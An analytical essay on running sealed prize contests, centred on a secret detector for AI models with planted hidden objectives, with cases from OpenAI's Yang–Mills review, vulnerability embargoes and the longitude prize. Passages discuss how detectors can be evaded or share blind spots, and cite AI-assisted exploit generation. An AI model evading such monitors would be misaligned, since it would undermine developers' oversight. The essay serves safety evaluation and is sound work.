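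The company gave its 1,147-page proof to five physicists and published nothing about how it worked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. It withheld the version in ordinary mathematical prose, which it did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

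On 25 November, the committee explained its work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A sealed panel had found a specification gap in a proof that a computer accepted, which is good evidence that such panels can be useful.

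Outsiders raised a different objection as soon as they could see the code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, notes that the official description of the prize problem excludes proofs of "weak existence", which show that a series of approximations has some limit but establish little about that limit. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind, so the company's claim to have solved part of the prize problem was misleading. This is one critic's view, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description, was on the committee. But other experts can now read the theorem and decide for themselves, whereas before 10 November they had only OpenAI's description of it.

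OpenAI had also announced "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known elementary particles. The committee didn't release the material on this until 25 November, so for a month nobody outside could check the claim. The same critic then objected, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that the new theory had no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. If the sponsor of a sealed prize announced an award in similarly broad terms, outsiders might never be able to object.

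The committee gave in partly because of public criticism. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results had called for immediate publication, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI had also announced a computer science result on 26 October, and Inc. Russia reported that the three experts reviewing it had asked the company to publish the proof at once. Two of them had helped formulate the hypothesis that the proof claimed to refute, so they had a personal interest in the outcome, but because the proof was public, nobody had to rely on their impartiality.

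Douglas and colleagues still defended a short, fixed delay, which would let a panel publish its assessment with the work. However, they concluded that the group applying a policy on delays should not also set it. Physicists had not yet discussed what the policy should be, so the committee released the remaining material at once, marked as unassessed. The judges of a sealed prize could publish their rules in advance, but they couldn't let critics examine the evidence without ending the secrecy.

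### Results nobody can build on

If judges confirm that a method works but keep it secret, other researchers get no ideas they can use. Mint reports that OpenAI's proof built on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If Balaban's papers had been sealed, neither other mathematicians nor OpenAI's model could have built on them.

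Researchers can sometimes use a file that nobody has explained. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations from it. They could not have done this with only a sealed verdict or a zero-knowledge proof.

They may also need to check that the explanation matches the file. In September OpenAI had published a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, Hindustan Times reports. Anyone who read the paper to learn the verified proof would have learned a different one. The same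 could happen with the detector if the entrant deposited a working program with a description of an earlier version, because the commitment would fix both files without showing that they agree.

Announcing a sealed result can also discourage other work. The mathematician Terence Tao compared knowing that a solution exists to hearing the ending of a film, because people then explore the problem less richly. Bañuelos adds that young researchers may not know whether to continue with a problem that has an unchecked solution. Gidney expected Google's announcement to have the opposite effect, and it did attract many people to the problem. Both effects are plausible. A rival company might try harder to find the detector's method, while a doctoral student might choose another subject because someone else already has the answer and the prize.

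Publication doesn't guarantee that people can build on a result. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* describes mathematicians' concern that they can't extend results without knowing how the model reached them. One young mathematician and his colleague had the proof that an AI model had found, so they were able to understand and rewrite it, which took them ten days.

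### Safety methods other developers cannot use

If the detector works, the sponsor presumably wants every developer of powerful models to use it. Suppose there are five such developers, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a model with a dangerous hidden objective. The detector would reduce this to 2%. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets out is:

- 41% if nobody uses the detector;
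- 36% if only the entrant's company uses it;
- 10% if all five use it.

The sealed detector would therefore provide only a small part of the benefit the sponsor paid for. The entrant may reply that publication would also help the other four developers train stronger and more dangerous models. Suppose it doubled every developer's initial risk to 20%, and the detector still caught four-fifths of the dangerous models. The total risk would be about 18%, half the risk when only one company has the detector. In this example, publication would have to raise the initial risk more than fourfold before sealing became the safer choice.

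These figures assume that the detector works as well after publication as before. If developers or their models could learn to evade it, publication might leave the risk at 41% or higher. The danger of evasion is greatest from people who deliberately plant objectives and can test their models against the detector.

A sponsor could run the sealed detector as a service in a secure enclave, so that other developers could use it without reading it. But they would have to upload their most valuable models to the enclave, and they couldn't adapt the detector to a new type of model. This arrangement would also help little with an entry that changes how models are trained, because developers would have to build the method into their own systems.

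### Credit that outsiders cannot check

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results and said in its press release that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Outside experts spent the next few days reading the almost 250-page paper. Scientific American reported that, according to these experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. The Yang–Mills committee likewise found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its proof relied on. Judges who know the literature well enough can find such omissions in a sealed entry.

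Outsiders would find it harder to recognise ideas taken from unpublished work. OpenAI says it began working on Navier–Stokes on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, then accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor, so neither side is neutral.

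OpenAI's published proof doesn't settle that dispute, but the two mathematicians can compare it with their own notes. If a sealed detector used a rival's unpublished idea, the rival would see only that somebody had won. A commitment would prove when the entrant had the file, but not where the idea came from. The judges could ask other researchers to deposit their own unpublished work for comparison, but few would do so without knowing whether their work was relevant, and any deposits would give the judges more secrets to protect.

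### Repeating the work under secrecy

A defender of sealed prizes can reply that the sponsor doesn't need the whole world to repeat the work, only one independent team. The escrow agent's rebuild, which uses the entrant's own code, would reproduce any mistakes in that code. A second team would instead work from the written method alone:

1. The entrant writes a full description of the method and deposits it with the rest of the entry.
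2. The escrow agent gives the second team the description, but no code, weights or training logs.
3. The team may ask the entrant questions in writing. The agent records the answers and adds them to the description.
4. The team builds its own detector and publishes a commitment to it.
5. The judges run both detectors on the same new models and compare the answers, model by model.

Suppose the entrant's detector gets 38 of 40 models right and the second team's gets 29. If both detectors were 95% accurate and made their errors independently, their scores would differ by more than four only about 2% of the time, so a difference of nine would need an explanation. The description might omit an important step. The entrant's program might rely on an accidental difference between the two kinds of model, such as how the judges saved them, that the second team's program ignores. Or the second team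 might have done the work badly. The judges could have the entrant and the second team look for the cause together, but would then need new models for another test.

Two similar scores would be good evidence that the description is complete and that the result doesn't depend on one team's code. But if the method detects traces left by planting an objective, rather than the objective itself, both detectors will succeed for the same wrong reason. The second team should therefore also train some of the test models, using its own recipes. This wouldn't help if all the recipes left the same traces.

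Adding a second team of five to a panel of five would increase the risk of a leak. If each person had a 5% chance of leaking the entry, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 23% to 40%. The sponsor could have an AI agent do some of the work in an enclave and delete the agent afterwards, but the judges would then have to check that it had followed the description competently.

Repeating the work would catch more errors, especially mistakes in code and missing steps. It would also show the judges that someone could rebuild the detector from the description, which would make the entry more useful to researchers if the secrecy ever ended. Until then, other researchers would still have nothing to build on, and other developers still could not use the method unless the entrant agreed to share it.

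The second team could make the judges more accountable if an independent body chose it and it could publish a dissenting verdict. Outsiders would still have to trust the team, as they trust the panel. The team could do almost nothing to settle who deserves the credit, because someone who had stolen the method could describe it as well as its inventor could.

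## Combining the checks and ending the secrecy

Each check on a sealed entry misses something, so a sponsor with a billion dollars at stake would probably use several. The table illustrates one way to combine them for the detector, using invented numbers of people. The hidden test comes before the panel because most entries will probably fail it, and the judges won't have to read those entries.

| Step | Who learns what | What stops the process |
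|---|---|---|
| 1. Commitment and deposit | The public sees the hash and the exact claim. Two people at the escrow agent see the whole entry while they rebuild it. | The deposit doesn't match the hash, or the rebuilt detector doesn't work. |
| 2. Hazard screening | Three screeners read a description of the method, without the code or weights. | The screeners decide that the entry is safe to publish. The entrant must then publish it or withdraw. |
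| 3. Hidden test in an enclave | Nobody reads the detector. The judges see how many models of each kind it classified correctly. | The score is below the pass mark. |
| 4. Panel | Five judges, including the critic, read everything. | The critic demonstrates a serious flaw. |
| 5. Second team | Five engineers read the description and build their own detector from it. | The two detectors disagree and nobody can explain why. |
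| 6. Public verdict | The public sees the claim, the scores and any dissent. | An outsider shows that the claim or the test was unsuitable. |
| 7. Staged payment | The public sees each payment and the reason for it. | Someone finds a serious error before the next payment. |
| 8. Release | Everyone sees the entry. | An independent board votes for a short extension. |

If the entrant repairs a flaw that the critic finds, the process starts again with the repaired detector.

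Fifteen people have read at least a description of the method by the end of step 5. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 54%. At 1% each, it is 14%. The sponsor therefore has to decide whether the evidence from each extra check justifies showing the entry to more people.

### How the evidence adds up

The sponsor can combine the results with Bayes' rule, starting with the odds that the claim is true and multiplying them by a factor for each check the entry passes. The factor is the chance that a working detector would pass the check, divided by the chance that a useless one would. For a pass mark of 36 out of 40, the earlier figures of 95% for a good detector and 8% for a much worse one give a factor of about 12.

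Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 before any checks, the hidden test has a factor of 10, the panel 5 and the second team 10. Passing the test changes the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. The panel's approval raises them to 50 to 99, or about 34%, and a successful replication to 500 to 99, or about 83%. A more sceptical sponsor who started from 1 to 999 would reach only 33%. The judges could publish the factors with their verdict so readers can apply them to their own starting odds.

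Multiplying the factors is valid only if a useless detector that passes one check is no more likely than other useless detectors to pass the next. This isn't true if the checks share a blind spot. Imagine 10,000 entries, of which 100 work and 9,900 don't, and suppose for simplicity that the working ones pass every check. Suppose also that 5% of the useless detectors, or 495, respond to traces left by planting an objective, and that these also pass every check. Each check used alone would still have the same factor as before, but the combined result would be very different.

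| Checks passed | Chance that the claim is true, if errors are independent | Chance that the claim is true, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Hidden test | 9% | 9% |
| Test and panel | 34% | 15% |
| Test, panel and second team | 83% | 17% |

After all three checks, about 499 useless detectors remain alongside the 100 working ones, and nearly all of the 499 are in the blind spot. A fourth check with the same blind spot, however strict, would leave the chance that a surviving detector works at about 17%. A fourth check that caught nine-tenths of the useless detectors in the blind spot would raise it to about 67%. For such a check, the judges might use models whose hidden objectives arose by accident, if they can find any.

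Using the same AI tools could also give the critic and the second team the same blind spots. In 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained about duplicate reports of security flaws, describing "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People whose tools find the same flaws may well miss the same ones, so the critic and the second team should use different models where they can.

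### Paying in stages

A detector that the panel approves has a 34% chance of working, so a sponsor that paid the whole prize at that point would usually be paying for a useless one. It could pay a small part then and the rest as the evidence improves. Britain's Board of Longitude tried this with John Harrison. His timekeeper had performed well within the required accuracy on voyages to the West Indies in 1761 and 1764, but the Board objected that he hadn't satisfactorily shown how it worked, according to History of Information.

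The National Maritime Museum's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* records the terms the Board proposed in 1765. Harrison would get £7,500 once he had fully explained the timekeeper's principles and handed over his timekeepers for public use. He would get another £10,000 once other timekeepers could find longitude to within half a degree in a trial.

In August 1765 Harrison took the watch apart and explained it under oath to six men the Board had appointed. Nevil Maskelyne, a member of the Board, insisted on attending too. Harrison complains in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* that the Board took the watch away when he had expected only a formal handover. Maskelyne's notes later appeared in print with Harrison's own explanation, which made public what Harrison had disclosed to seven people.

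The Board paid the £7,500 that October, which brought Harrison's total to £10,000, half of the reward. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the Board refused to pay the other half until he had made two more timekeepers and submitted them to whatever trials it chose. Harrison was over seventy and losing his sight, and he considered the money lost. Parliament eventually paid him through a clause in a spending bill, without further trials. Gould (1995) says he received the second £10,000, though other accounts give a lower sum.

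The Board had good reason to ask whether anyone could make another timekeeper, since one watch would not have been enough for a navy. But because it required Harrison to make the copies himself, the result depended as much on his health as on his design. A second team working from the description would better test whether it is complete. The Board also left itself free to choose the trials after Harrison had disclosed his secret. A prize sponsor should fix the pass mark for every stage before the entrant discloses anything, and put the full prize in escrow.

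For a billion-dollar prize, the sponsor might pay $100 million after the panel's approval, $400 million after the second team succeeds, and $500 million two years after release if nobody has found a serious flaw. Outsiders would then have two years to examine the work while the sponsor could still withhold half the prize. The entrant would also have a reason to want an early release, even of a dangerous method, so the entrant shouldn't choose the release date.

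### Paying only for published work

The sponsor could avoid most of this procedure by refusing secret entries. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, doesn't accept submissions. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a recognised refereed publication, survive at least two years of examination, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution only after it meets these conditions.

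The institute keeps its deliberations confidential for 50 years unless its governing and advisory boards agree to release them sooner, and it doesn't explain its decisions to authors. Mathematicians can accept an unexplained verdict because they have the proof and can judge it for themselves. In a sealed contest, people who can't see an entry need the judges' reasons.

Even a machine-checked proof doesn't shorten the wait. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, had passed formal verification. The Clay Mathematics Institute replied in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind its rules still hold, and that they concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. A sealed prize could establish that such a proof is correct, but it could never meet the requirement of acceptance.

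ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest for AI systems that is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, keeps its test tasks secret but requires entrants to release their code under a permissive licence before they receive official scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams took part in 2025 despite this condition, although the top-scoring team won only $25,000 and few entrants can have had a valuable secret to give up. The 2026 contest also has smaller prizes for teams that publish by earlier deadlines, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. These prizes reduce the incentive to hide good ideas until the end.

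A large enough prize could attract even companies with trade secrets. Suppose the detector's method is worth $200 million to a company as long as nobody else has it. Under ARC Prize's rule, the company would have to publish before it knew whether it had won. A $1 billion prize would still make entering worthwhile if the company thought it had more than a 20% chance of winning.

For a sponsor worried mainly about trade secrets, paying only for published work looks better than a sealed contest because it costs less and lets many more people look for errors. But it would also reward people for publishing dangerous methods. A sponsor could require publication by default and use the sealed procedure only for entries that the screeners consider hazardous.

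Another option is to split the entry into a public claim and a secret recipe. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, did something similar in a trial (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a software company, the team named the affected product and the date it would publish the details, but gave no technical information. A prize sponsor could likewise announce the detector's score and release date.

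Rivals would still learn from the announcement that there is something to find. When rumours prompted OpenAI to try the remaining Millennium problems, it used up to 10,000 AI agents and had a Navier–Stokes solution in about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Rediscovering the detector would probably take longer, because rivals would have to train and test models.

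The entrant might instead publish a working detector and keep secret only the method for building new ones. But the detector might reveal that method, much as a software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a security researcher describes using a language model to compare a program before and after a patch. Within half an hour he had a working attack on unpatched copies.

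### What embargoes on software flaws show

Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. This embargo is like sealing a prize entry until a set release date. Google's Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a repair and another 30 for users to install it. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not the company has repaired the flaw, and will shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

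From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a fix is available. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the people responsible for the software are making progress, and shortens the target to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the period open-ended by default, to allow time for complex fixes.

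Embargoes are getting shorter because several people using AI now often find the same flaw at about the same time. wtarreau (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, wrote that the Linux kernel's security list had begun to receive duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. The Decoder describes a Linux flaw whose finder had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Within hours, other people independently found and published the same type of flaw, before any distributor had a fix ready.

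Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws need a different deadline. Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports. Likewise, a sealed entry that describes a very dangerous method may be worth keeping secret for longer, but the danger doesn't make the secret more likely to last.

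In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that shorter deadlines may lead software maintainers to burn out and give up. But longer embargoes don't guarantee repairs. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 after finding that its developers usually either repaired a flaw within three weeks or missed the deadline, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026, it knew of repairs for only 629.

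A software embargo gives someone time to make a repair that reduces the danger. A method that helps developers train stronger models can't be repaired, and it may be just as dangerous after a year. Sealing the entry only postpones the danger if nobody has a plan for using the time, so the sponsor should say what it expects people to do while the entry is sealed. For example, other developers might use the detector through an enclave while researchers look for ways to stop people from evading it.

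### When to release the entry

The sponsor can estimate how long the secret will last. Suppose three rival teams are working on the problem, each with an independent 2% chance per month of finding the method. The chance that none has found it is 48% after one year, 23% after two and 3% after five. If news of the award attracts six more such teams, the one-year chance falls to 11%. A rule that sealed the entry for decades would probably still be in force after another team had found the method.

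The main release condition should therefore be a fixed date, for example one year after the verdict. An independent board could grant one six-month extension, but only if four of its five members vote for it. If the board can't agree or nobody acts, the entry is released on schedule. Project Zero has largely stopped negotiating individual deadlines because it now finds too many flaws, but a sponsor with a single winning entry could consider an extension.

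A sealed method should also be released if someone else publishes it, because the seal then protects nobody. The escrow agent could check for this by comparing published work with the deposit. A rival might publish vague guesses to see whether one triggers a release, so the rules should require the published description to be complete enough for the second team to build a detector from it. If another entrant submits the same method in confidence, the board should shorten the seal, since other people may have found it without telling anyone.

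The board should respond faster if a model that the detector had cleared causes serious harm, because investigators need to know why the detector missed the problem. It could give them the entry within seven days, the period Anthropic uses for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and decide about publication afterwards. It should act as quickly if someone steals the entry, because criminals might otherwise have the method while other developers don't.

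If someone finds that the detector doesn't work, the judges should publicly withdraw their verdict at once, even if the details have to stay secret. Otherwise developers may keep releasing models because the detector approved them. The judges could add the date and the reason to the original verdict, as Anthropic does when it withdraws a published flaw (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The failed method may still help train stronger models, so the board would have to decide separately whether to publish it.

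The board could also release the entry gradually. Companies with early access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws, at first asked for confidentiality agreements about its findings. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that more defenders could use the information, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The detector could go first to other developers' safety teams, then to university researchers, and finally to everyone.

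The entrant must agree to all these conditions before the contest and grant the necessary licences. When the board confirms that a condition has occurred, three of the five key holders open the deposit.

### Who decides that an entry is too dangerous to publish

The entrant knows the method best but has reasons to exaggerate the danger of publishing it. A sealed entry attracts fewer critics, a warning of danger makes the discovery sound more important, and the entrant can collect the prize while keeping a trade secret. The sponsor may also have its own motives, for example to keep the entry sealed so that only it can use the method, or to publish it and get credit for the result.

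Independent screeners should therefore make the decision. They should include someone who trains large models and can judge whether the method would make such models stronger, but whose job and investments wouldn't benefit from it. The screeners would ask the entrant what the method would let a developer do that it can't do now, how soon others are likely to find the method, and what a delay would achieve. A different body should write the policy that the screeners apply. The committee on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof reached the same conclusion about its own work.

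To discourage entrants from exaggerating the danger of their methods, the sponsor could forbid them to use a sealed method to train stronger models themselves. An entrant who believes such use is dangerous should be willing to accept this, while one who wants to protect a commercial advantage would lose most of it. The rule would be hard to enforce inside a private company, but the sponsor could require audits and withhold the final payment if they revealed a breach. Paying less for sealed entries would be a worse deterrent because it would also penalise honest entrants, and someone with a dangerous method might describe it as harmless to earn the full prize.

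The screeners could also keep a record of how well people predict danger. Anthropic's ledger can show up to three severity ratings for a flaw, from Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainers. Prize organizers could similarly record how dangerous the entrant and each screener think an entry is, then publish those estimates when they release the entry. In later contests, they could give less weight to estimates from people who had repeatedly overstated the danger.

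Screeners will still make mistakes. Suppose ten entrants claim that their methods are dangerous, and only one is right. If the screeners recognise a real danger 90% of the time and wrongly accept an exaggerated claim 20% of the time, about two-thirds of the entries they seal will be safe to publish. They would also have a 10% chance of publishing the dangerous one. Nobody can undo publication, whereas an unnecessary seal ends on the release date. The screeners can therefore seal entries when in doubt, as long as the sponsor keeps the seal short and doesn't postpone the release.
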